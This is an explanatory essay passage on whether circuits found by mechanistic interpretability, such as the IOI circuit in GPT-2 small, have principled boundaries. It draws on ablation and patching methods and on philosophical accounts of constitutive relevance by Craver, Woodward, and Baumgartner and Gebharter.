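# Do mechanisms inside trained neural networks have non-arbitrary boundaries?

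## What is a circuit, and in what ways could its boundary be arbitrary?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts and processes responsible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is necessary because developers design the training process, not the mechanism it produces. One of the field's main products is the circuit, a subgraph of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces a given behaviour, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. Reporting a circuit means drawing a boundary between some components and the rest of the network. Whether that boundary reflects the network's structure or the analyst's choices depends on how researchers draw it, which in turn depends on how language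 models compute.

### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Along the way the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its own output to what is already there:

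xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ + mᵢ

Here xᵢ is the stream on entering layer i, hᵢⱼ is the output of that layer's j-th attention head, and mᵢ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens ("attends" to them) and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the stream at the current position. An MLP block transforms the vector at a single position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the sum into logits.

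This additive structure lets researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, together with the input encoding and the final output. Since the stream is a sum, the input to any component contains the output of every earlier component as a separate term, and each such term is an edge from the earlier component to the later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is very small by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Counting one node per head gives 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. Each head takes in the stream in three ways, as queries, keys and values, which together determine where the head attends and what it copies. Counting these inputs separately raises the number of edges to 32,491.

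A graph like this has no obvious place to cut, because nearly every earlier part of a transformer has an edge to every later one. The edges differ mainly in how much they carry, and some carry almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never affect each other. Researchers have to experiment to find out which edges matter for a behaviour.

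### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to making the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. It ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

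To learn what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output and observe how the logits change. Three kinds of replacement are common.

- Zero ablation puts in zeros. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, however, and later components may rely on the average level of a signal, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three unrelated names ("When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to"). The average keeps what these prompts share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name is due. It drops the particular names and any trace of one name occurring twice.
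- Resample ablation puts in the component's value on a single altered prompt.

Resample ablation is a case of activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose the clean prompt is the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt is the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the internal values, then runs it a third time with one value swapped. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run, and if the answer shifts towards "John", the component was needed for the original answer. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run, and if the answer shifts back towards "Mary", the component was enough to restore the behaviour.

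Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a case where a component C depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising reveals both. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, denoising reveals both, but noising A alone has no effect because B still supplies the signal. An analyst who uses only one of the two methods can therefore miss a component that the model uses.

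Researchers test a candidate circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing the circuit's output with the full model's. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two match. Wang and colleagues measure it by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. Many others report the ratio F(C)/F(M) as a percentage.

### The circuit reported in 2022

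Three steps are enough to solve IOI: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit in GPT-2 small that carries out roughly this procedure with 26 attention heads, which fall into seven groups. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. To do this they used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes what a head sends along chosen edges only.

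| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it stands |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence, turning the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
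| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and push its logit down |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little normally, but copy the name when the name movers are out of action |

Two of these groups don't fit easily with the idea of a part that does a job. The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. The team discovered the backup heads by knocking out all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They guess that this comes from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. The eight backup heads contribute little to the behaviour in the intact model and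 a good deal in a damaged one, so it is hard to say whether they belong to the mechanism.

The circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, for a faithfulness of 87%. Wang and colleagues did not regard this as sufficient, so they also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that it and the full model should still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads gave small discrepancies. However, a search for bad cases found sets where the discrepancy reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model evidently uses components that the circuit leaves out. The MLP blocks were never candidates for inclusion. The team left them running throughout, although the model cannot do the task when all of the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

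The 87% figure now looks less reliable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit under different ablation methods. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well over 100%, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also varied widely across prompts, which the averages don't show, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, so comparing two scores requires checking that the tests match.

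### Mechanisms, and a vocabulary from biology

The talk of circuits goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of an image-recognition network at OpenAI. The nodes of a circuit were features, and the edges were the weights between them. A feature was a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often just a single neuron, that responds to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head. Olah and colleagues took neuroscience and cell biology as their models, and hoped to learn about networks through the kind of patient, part-by-part study that microscopes made possible for living tissue. Neuroscientists had long spoken of circuits of neurons, and the related term "circuit motif", a wiring pattern that recurs across many networks, came from systems biology. The methods were also similar to those of neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) remarks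 that the tools of this early work would have been familiar to Hubel and Wiesel, the physiologists who mapped the visual cortex.

The biological model came with a standard of evidence: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. But it has no rule for where a circuit stops. Under the glossary definition in *Zoom In*, any subgraph counts as a circuit. When Olah and colleagues explain how the network detects curves, they mention a long tail of smaller connections but set them aside as secondary.

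Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for longer, mostly with biological examples. The "new mechanists" hold that much of science explains by describing mechanisms. Their founding paper, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so as to produce regular changes. A more recent paper, *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* by Craver, Glennan and Povich, defines a mechanism as a collection of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. Its example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Certain sensory neurons, motor neurons and muscles are responsible for this, but many other parts of the worm are not. The relation between the responsible parts and the phenomenon is called constitutive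 relevance.

In IOI, the prompt corresponds to the touch and the preference for Mary to the retreat. We then have to decide which components in between are parts of the mechanism and which are merely parts of GPT-2. The definition alone does not settle this, because the answer depends on what "responsible" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have generally not tried to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. But in 2007 Craver proposed an experimental test for parthood, in which a component is part of a mechanism if changing the component changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the component.

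Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability research seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, yet *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. In practice, many researchers use a weaker notion. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they acknowledge that what counts as a circuit depends on the method used to find it. This notion is weaker because a subgraph can recover a behaviour without being responsible for it in the full model.

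### Four ways to be arbitrary

A circuit's boundary is arbitrary if the analyst could have drawn it elsewhere with equal justification. This can happen for four reasons, and the IOI circuit illustrates all of them.

A circuit's boundary could be arbitrary because it depends on which behaviour the experimenter chooses to explain. Wang and colleagues explained why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John". Explaining why it says "Mary" at all is a broader task, because the model gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and a component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference between them. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly determines which of these questions the experimenter is asking. Zero ablation destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it, while mean ablation preserves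 that information. They support this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries information about token positions that is the same for every input. That edge belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

A circuit's boundary also depends on which prompts researchers count as IOI. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model preferred John 23% of the time, and the S-inhibition heads attended to the extra "Mary", which their account of the circuit does not cover. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own IOI prompts, far below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, although some of the difference may come from how each study defines success.

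A circuit's boundary also depends on the choice of units, because a circuit made of whole heads cannot include only part of one. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals at once, one for the name to avoid and the other for the position to avoid. By feeding the heads altered versions of each, they could approximate the resulting logit difference as 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when inverted. The two signals share nodes in a graph of heads, but they might be separate nodes in a graph of features, which would let an analyst include one in a circuit and leave out the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a recent move toward circuits built from sparse features, which are directions that a training procedure extracts from a model's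 activations. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that heads, neurons or layers are natural units at all, partly because a single head or neuron often does several unrelated things.

A circuit's boundary also depends on the threshold a component or edge must clear to be included. After knocking out the name movers, Wang and colleagues kept eight backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they say they chose arbitrarily. At 1% or 4%, the circuit might not have had 26 heads in total. The problem is general because effects come in all sizes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as a trade-off between size and performance, and consider recovering 80% of a behaviour with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. That is a sensible way to compare circuits, but it does not determine where to set the threshold.

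Finally, several different circuits may account for the same behavior. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues assembled a cruder circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. This left 13 heads, half as many as in the full circuit, yet its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. The full circuit did better on completeness when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but both circuits failed about equally under the search for bad cases. Faithfulness alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit. Competing circuits also need not be nested, as these two are. Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that carry out the same computation on a copying task.

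A boundary can be arbitrary in one of these ways without being arbitrary in the others. Suppose the behaviour is preferring Mary to John on the 15 templates, and the units are heads. The five name movers and negative name movers have the largest direct effects on the answer, so any cut-off on direct effects that admits another head also admits them. The boundary is more arbitrary for the backup heads, whose inclusion depends on the cut-off. This may not matter much, since Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of backup heads hardly changes how the circuit behaves.

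The choice of circuit can also be arbitrary when the choice of threshold is not. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical, separate circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either succeeds. If every component in either circuit had a large effect within that circuit and all other components had none, the threshold would pose no problem, but an analyst who reported one circuit as the mechanism would still have picked it arbitrarily. Dependence on the choice of behaviour is a separate issue. Craver and colleagues hold that there are mechanisms for the things a worm does, but no mechanism of the worm itself. If they are right, an analyst has to choose a behaviour before there is any boundary to find, but it does not follow that the analyst also decides where that boundary lies.

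## How does mutual manipulability decide what is part of a mechanism, and is the test coherent?

Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a book about what makes an explanation in neuroscience good. In his view, a good explanation of how a system does something describes every relevant component and nothing else. To meet that standard, a scientist needs a way to tell a mechanism's components from everything else going on in the same place.

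Something can be inside a system without being part of the mechanism for a given phenomenon. A car's hubcaps are parts of the car, but they have nothing to do with the mechanism that makes it run. Other cases are harder because the thing is closely tied to the phenomenon. When someone performs a mental task, for example, blood flow increases in the working parts of the brain, which is how MRI scanners can locate them. Craver doesn't count the increase as part of the mechanism, because people could still do the task if an experimenter prevented the increase. The heart poses the opposite problem, because the task does depend on it. In word-stem completion, a memory test, people see the first few letters of a word and supply the rest. They couldn't do this if their hearts stopped, but Craver treats the heartbeat as a background condition, not as part of the mechanism.

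So the task increases blood flow but doesn't depend on that increase. The task does depend on the heart, but the heart beats much the same whether or not anyone is completing words. Craver's test therefore requires dependence in both directions.

### The test and the experiments behind it

Suppose a system S does something, ψ, and a thing X inside it does something else, φ. In the case of the roundworm that backs away from a touch on the head, S is the worm, ψ is its backing away, X is a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML, and φ is that neuron's firing. As Craver and colleagues restate the test, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if X is a part of S and two further conditions hold:

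- CR1: when an ideal intervention sets φ to some value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- CR2: when an ideal intervention sets ψ to some value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

The functions f and g express the idea that each activity varies with the other. It is enough that some change to each activity changes the other under the conditions relevant to what we are trying to explain.

The test can't tell us whether the choice of a behaviour as ψ and a unit as X is arbitrary, because we have to make both choices before we can apply it. It also sets no minimum size for "some change", so it may count more things as components than Craver wanted. Concentrating can raise a person's heart rate slightly, and on a strict reading of CR2 that would be enough for the heart to pass.

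The two conditions come from three kinds of experiment common in neuroscience. Craver calls them interlevel experiments because the scientist intervenes on a part and measures the whole, or the other way round.

- Inhibit a part and observe the whole. A researcher destroys the ALML neuron, taps the worm's head and sees whether the worm still backs away. Studies of brain damage have the same logic: people with damage to the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, can lose the ability to recognise familiar faces. Ablating an attention head is also an experiment of this kind.
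- Stimulate a part and observe the whole. The researcher passes a current into the neuron and sees whether the worm backs away without a tap.
- Engage the whole and record the part. The researcher taps the worm's head and records from the neuron while the worm responds. Scanning people's brains while they look at faces is another example.

Inhibiting or stimulating a part tests CR1, and engaging the whole tests CR2. One could also prevent the whole from acting and watch the part, but Craver set this aside in 2007 because neuroscientists rarely do it. Craver and colleagues now regard it as the control condition for engaging the whole, since a recording made during a tap means little without one made when nobody is tapping.

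The case for combining these experiments is that each makes up for a weakness in another. Brain scans pick up anything that changes during a task, including blood flow, while inhibition experiments pick up anything the task needs, including a beating heart. Something that shows up in both is a better candidate for a component than something that shows up in only one.

### What follows from a mixed result

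Craver holds that passing both conditions of the test is enough to show that a part is relevant, and that failing both is enough to show that it is irrelevant. Philosophers disagree about what follows when a part passes only one. Craver and colleagues hold that the question then stays open. They point out that Craver described the test as sufficient, worded it with "if" and never with "only if", and gave counterexamples to the claim that every component must pass. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), argue that the test makes sense only if passing it is both necessary and sufficient for relevance, so that failing either condition is enough to exclude a part.

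| Candidate | Does changing it change the whole? | Does engaging the whole change it? | If the test is only sufficient | If it is necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worm's touch neuron | Yes | Yes | Component | Component |
| Increased blood flow during a task | No | Yes | Open | Not a component |
| The heartbeat during word-stem completion | Yes | No | Open | Not a component |
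| A neuron that serves some unrelated behaviour | No | No | Not a component | Not a component |

Craver and colleagues are right about the wording. Craver claims that a component is relevant if it passes both CR1 and CR2, and that it is not relevant if it fails both. The second claim is equivalent to saying that a relevant component must pass at least one of the conditions. The stronger reading requires that a component is not relevant if it fails even one, and Craver doesn't say that in the passage that sets out the test.

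But Baumgartner and Casini have the stronger case about how Craver uses the test. Blood flow is a mixed case, and he says that scientists can rule it out because it fails CR1. The heart is a mixed case too. If mixed results leave the question open, the test can't rule out the correlates and background conditions it was supposed to exclude. Only the stronger reading gives a complete boundary, because the weaker one would leave undecided a wide range of things that could include almost anything found in a brain scan or a lesion study.

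The stronger reading, however, can wrongly exclude parts of a mechanism. If a system has spare parts that take over when one fails, inhibiting a part may change nothing. Craver deals with this by assuming that experimenters have cancelled out any such compensation with further interventions. In the model that Wang and colleagues imagined, with two identical circuits side by side, knocking out a component of one circuit makes a difference only if the experimenter has already disabled the other circuit. The same goes for every component of both circuits. Under Craver's assumption, mutual manipulability would therefore count both circuits as parts of the mechanism and wouldn't require anyone to choose between them.

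### What makes an intervention ideal

CR1 and CR2 refer to ideal interventions, a notion Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward explains causation in terms of manipulation. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible ideal intervention on X would change Y while other relevant variables stay fixed.

Not every manipulation will do, because a manipulation of X can change Y by some other route. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, but they recover faster anyway because of the placebo effect. Recovery goes along with taking the drug, even when the experimenter decides who takes it, and yet the drug doesn't cause recovery. To exclude cases like this, Woodward requires an ideal intervention I on X with respect to Y to meet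 four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I overrides the other causes of X, so that X depends on I alone.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a path that doesn't go through X.

The placebo case breaks condition 3 because handing over the pill affects recovery directly as well as through the drug. Condition 2 would fail if some patients also got the drug from their own doctors, and condition 4 would fail if the experimenter tended to choose patients who were already improving. An intervention that meets all four conditions is often called surgical, while one that acts on Y by a separate path, as in the placebo case, is called fat-handed.

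### The incoherence argument

CR2 requires an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to one of its own parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that such an intervention is impossible. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of potassium ions leaving certain cells, the cells losing pressure, and their tissue collapsing.

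The argument has two premises besides Woodward's definitions and CR2. One is supervenience, meaning that the whole cannot change its behaviour unless at least one of the relevant parts changes too. (A part can still change slightly without affecting the whole.) The other is that constitution is not causation, so a whole and its parts don't cause one another. Most philosophers who work on mechanisms accept this, partly because causes normally come before their effects while changes in a whole and its parts overlap in time, and partly because causes and effects should be distinct things. Craver and colleagues cite the philosopher David Lewis's remark that his speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause him to speak the first half of it.

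The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the release of potassium and the other cellular events constitute the folding. By CR2, there must be an ideal intervention I on the folding that also changes, say, the release of potassium.
2. An ideal intervention on the folding has to cause the folding.
3. Because of supervenience, the folding can't change unless some cellular event changes. Anyone who changes the folding by means of I therefore changes a cellular event as well, so by Woodward's definition I is also a cause of that event.
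4. That leaves three ways in which I could cause both:
   - Diagram A: I → folding → cellular event
   - Diagram B: I → cellular event → folding
   - Diagram C: folding ← I → cellular event
5. In diagram A the whole causes the part, and in diagram B the part causes the whole. Both are impossible if constitution is not causation.
6. In diagram C, I reaches the cellular event by a path that doesn't go through the folding. If that event is the release of potassium, this violates condition 3, so I is not an ideal intervention after all. If it is some other event and the release of potassium doesn't change, I has not done what CR2 requires.

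So no ideal intervention on the folding can change the release of potassium. Touching a mimosa affects the whole plant and its cells at the same time, and so would anything else that made the leaves fold. A tap on the worm's head is likewise a fat-handed intervention on the worm and its touch neuron.

How much this damages the test depends on which reading of it is right. If a component must pass both conditions, then nothing is a component of anything, because nothing can pass CR2. If Craver meant only the two claims that Craver and colleagues attribute to him, the result is less absurd, but the test could still never establish that anything is a component. It could exclude blood flow, because every part fails CR2 and any part that also fails CR1 is irrelevant, but whether the rest are components would stay open.

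The argument doesn't depend heavily on supervenience. Craver and colleagues show that the same problem arises from parthood alone, because no one can intervene on a whole so that it then affects its own part. They also distinguish this from ordinary fat-handedness. Chemotherapy kills healthy cells along with cancerous ones, and a better drug might avoid this, but no better technique would let an experimenter change a whole without changing any of its parts.

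I think the most that follows is that CR2 misdescribes a good kind of experiment. Researchers who tap a worm's head and record from a neuron still learn something about how the worm works. Craver and colleagues agree. They no longer treat the tap as an intervention on the whole, but as an intervention on the input that starts the process, and they base their replacement, matched interlevel experiments, on this view. Kistler, in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, also accepts that Woodward's requirements make mutual manipulability impossible for a mechanism and its constituents.

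### Which commitment to give up

The philosopher Romero described the problem as an inconsistent triad: Woodward's account of causation, Craver's mutual manipulability, and the claim that wholes and parts don't cause each other. Any two of these seem to rule out the third. For example, if parts and wholes pass Craver's test, and passing it requires ideal interventions of the kind that reveal causes, then parts and wholes cause each other.

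Leuridan had already argued in 2012 that this conclusion follows from Woodward's theory. He showed that every intervention that is ideal by Craver's definition is also ideal by Woodward's, so a part and a whole that are mutually manipulable must cause each other. On this view, constitution is a special form of causation that runs in both directions. Diagrams A and B are then possible, and the incoherence disappears. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, also concludes that many relations between levels are causal, but he argues for this by extending the notion of an ideal intervention.

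Few philosophers have followed Leuridan, because the resulting causal structure is so odd. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that it would be full of loops, and that influence would pass instantly between things that overlap in space and time. Romero adds that the whole would be a redundant cause of what its parts do. For example, if signals from neighbouring neurons are enough to make a neuron fire, the animal's behaviour as a whole isn't needed to cause the firing.

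A mechanism's boundary is supposed to separate its parts from things that merely interact with it. If being a part is itself a matter of mutual causal influence, that influence can't distinguish the two, and the parthood condition must do so alone. Leuridan's other objections suggest that it can't. One concerns endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another, as some bacteria live inside the cells of insects. If being a part just means being located inside the whole, these bacteria count as parts of the insect. The bacteria and the insect can also affect each other, so the bacteria may pass the whole test although they are separate organisms. Location would exclude even less in a language model, where every attention head is inside the model.

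Leuridan's remaining objection is that experiments may not settle which relation holds between two things. A heater with a thermostat affects the temperature of a room, and the temperature affects the heater. A scientist who knew only that each responds to changes in the other couldn't tell whether they were part and whole or two things in a feedback loop. Leuridan offers two clues, parthood and timing, which he regards as partial and fallible. Timing helps because a part and a whole change together, while feedback usually takes time.

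Romero tried to keep all three members of the triad by proposing that a mechanism's behaviour and the organised activity of its components are one physical event, which scientists measure with instruments of different resolution. Someone who pushes a tyre, for example, makes it roll and makes its rubber molecules move, and can't do one without the other. On this view, interventions on mechanisms are always fat-handed and never reveal causation between levels, so the contradiction doesn't arise. But CR1 and CR2 can then no longer require *ideal* interventions, and Romero leaves it to others to work out what should replace them.

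Romero's proposal also has a problem with small parts. He holds that any intervention on a component is also an intervention on the whole. But destroying one neuron in the fusiform gyrus presumably makes no measurable difference to how well someone recognises faces, while destroying enough of them does. He concludes that a single neuron isn't a component, that a large enough group is, and that "constitutively relevant" is too vague to draw a sharp line between the two. In effect, he concedes that the boundary is partly indeterminate at fine scales. His conclusion also implies that whether something counts as a component depends on the size of the units scientists use to describe the brain.

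### Woodward's amendment

Woodward himself responded by changing the definition of an ideal intervention, mainly to address a problem about the mind rather than about mechanisms. Many philosophers believe that mental states supervene on brain states without being identical to them. If so, nobody can change a person's decision while holding the underlying brain state fixed, and the 2003 definitions then seem to imply that decisions never cause anything. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replied that such arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed.

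Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* sets out two of the reasons behind this reply. The first is an analogy with cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which helps prevent it. It would be a mistake to study the effect of total cholesterol by trying to change it while holding both kinds fixed, because the sum can't change unless one of them does. The second reason comes from drug trials. Researchers testing whether a drug cures a disease don't try to vary the drug while keeping its chemical composition constant, and they don't conclude from the impossibility of doing so that the drug has no effect.

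Woodward therefore wrote exemptions into the definitions. Under the amended condition 3, a path from I to Y may go through X or through anything on which X supervenes. Condition 4 has a matching exemption, and a test of whether X causes Y no longer requires holding fixed whatever X or Y supervenes on. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), Woodward again rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave its lower-level realisers unchanged.

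Baumgartner is not convinced that the analogy with cholesterol carries over to the mind. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its two kinds, but the philosophers Woodward wants to accommodate deny that a mental state is just a brain state. This worry seems less serious for mechanisms, since many people would accept that a worm's backing away is just the organised activity of its parts.

The amendment resolves the problem in diagram C. A tap on the worm's head can count as an intervention on the worm's behaviour with respect to its touch neuron, even though the tap reaches the neuron by its own path, because the behaviour supervenes on what the neuron and the other parts do. The worm can therefore satisfy CR2. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the contradiction returns in another form. Woodward's amended definition of causation also applies to wholes and parts, so if the worm's behaviour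 and the neuron's firing are mutually manipulable, each counts as a cause of the other, which most mechanists deny.

To block this, Baumgartner and Gebharter add a condition about time. X causes Y only if some possible intervention changes X at one time and Y at a strictly later time. Ordinary causes and effects can meet this condition, but a whole and its parts never can, because changes in the whole overlap with changes in its parts. Mutual manipulability is then consistent and no longer turns constitution into causation.

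### What the experiments are evidence for

The amended test is consistent, but scientists can no longer use it to find out what belongs to a mechanism, which was its appeal. Every intervention that satisfies the amended conditions is a common cause of a change in the whole and a change in the part, and a common cause is enough to produce a correlation. Falling air pressure moves a barometer and brings on a storm, although the barometer is not part of the storm. If a tap on the head makes the neuron fire and the worm back away, the neuron may be part of the mechanism, or the tap may have two separate effects. Baumgartner and Gebharter draw a diagram for each possibility and show that both imply exactly the same correlations under every such manipulation. They conclude that mutual manipulability gives no direct evidence of constitution.

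Their solution is to look for indirect evidence. If only common causes connected the whole and the parts, a scientist who tried enough different manipulations should eventually find one that changes the whole without changing any of the parts. If the parts constitute the whole, no such manipulation exists. Repeated failure to find one is therefore a reason to believe in constitution, because constitution explains the failures and common causes don't. Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion of fat-handedness requires that every intervention on the whole, in Woodward's amended sense, also cause a change in at least one member of the proposed set of parts. They count a set of parts as constitutively relevant if it meets this criterion and also passes mutual manipulability.

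Mutual manipulability prevents the set from being too large by excluding anything that makes no difference to the whole, while the fat-handedness criterion can reveal that the set is too small. If a biologist left the worm's motor neurons out of the proposed mechanism, someone could stimulate those neurons directly and make the worm back away without affecting anything in the set, so the set would fail the fat-handedness criterion. This suggests that a mechanism could have a definite boundary even if no single experiment on a single part would reveal it.

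The criterion applies to every possible intervention on the whole, but scientists can only try some of them, so Baumgartner and Gebharter accept that any claim to have identified the constituents may turn out to be wrong. They also say they have not tried their account on real scientific cases. Baumgartner and Casini later developed the same idea, that a phenomenon can't be separated from its constituents, into a full theory of constitution called No De-Coupling.

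## What do the repaired accounts count as a part?

Craver's test requires an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to one of its parts, which is impossible. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded by changing what the experimenter intervenes on. Baumgartner and Casini accepted that such interventions are impossible and used this impossibility to define what a part is.

### The phenomenon as a process

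Craver and colleagues blame some of the confusion on how mechanists draw mechanisms. The usual diagram has a large ellipse for the whole system and smaller ones below it for the parts, which makes it look as if every phenomenon belongs to an object with a clear edge. Many phenomena don't belong to such an object. When one neuron signals to another, the mechanism spans two cells, and when a river wears away its bank, there is no single object whose behaviour we are explaining.

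Craver and colleagues therefore describe a phenomenon as a process that begins with an input condition, ψin, and ends with an output condition, ψout. For the worm, ψin is the tap on the head and ψout is the backward movement. In between, the touch neuron fires, other neurons pass the signal on and muscles contract. The parts of the mechanism are the things that lie on the way from ψin to ψout. Craver and colleagues warn that a real process may look more like a rope of tangled fibres than a chain, because it can branch, rejoin and contain spare routes.

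This removes the incoherence. The tap is now an intervention on the input, which comes before the neuron's firing and doesn't contain it:

I → ψin → … → φ → … → ψout

Every arrow represents ordinary causation between separate events, so Woodward's conditions on ideal interventions apply as usual. Craver's original test involved only a whole and a part. Harinen and Prychitko had already suggested that these experiments involve three variables (an input, a part and an output), and Craver and colleagues credit them for it.

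### Matched interlevel experiments

The new test is called matched interlevel experiments, or MIE. To establish that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to ψ-ing, it is enough to meet four conditions:

- **CR1i:** when an experimenter brings about ψin but prevents or inhibits φ, ψout changes or fails to occur.
- **CR1e:** when an experimenter stimulates φ, ψout occurs.
- **CR2\*:** when an experimenter brings about ψin and ψout follows, φ occurs too.
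- **Matching:** the φ-ing in the first two experiments is of the same kind as the φ-ing in the third, and its values fall in an overlapping range.

Craver had already described all three experiments. For the worm, CR1i tests whether the tap can produce the movement without the touch neuron. CR1e tests whether the neuron can drive the movement, and CR2\* tests whether the tap drives the neuron while the worm is backing away.

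Craver and colleagues give two cases to show why Matching is needed. In one, a researcher touches the worm with a hair and sees a neuron fire in oscillating bursts. The researcher then stimulates the neuron with a steady train of 80 spikes per second, and the worm turns. The first activity occurs during the behaviour, and the second produces it. Calling both "activation" of the neuron would wrongly suggest that a single activity does both, when the experiments haven't shown that the bursts produce anything.

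The other case involves quantities. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make it fire fast enough to die. But no amount of brushing will kill the neuron, because the two experiments involve different ranges of firing rate.

Craver and colleagues admit that Matching is vague, since they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how far two ranges must overlap. The analyst has to judge both case by case, so MIE still depends partly on the analyst's judgement.

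### Constitution as causal betweenness

MIE is a claim about evidence for constitutive relevance. Craver and colleagues also claim that to be constitutively relevant is to lie causally between the input and the output.

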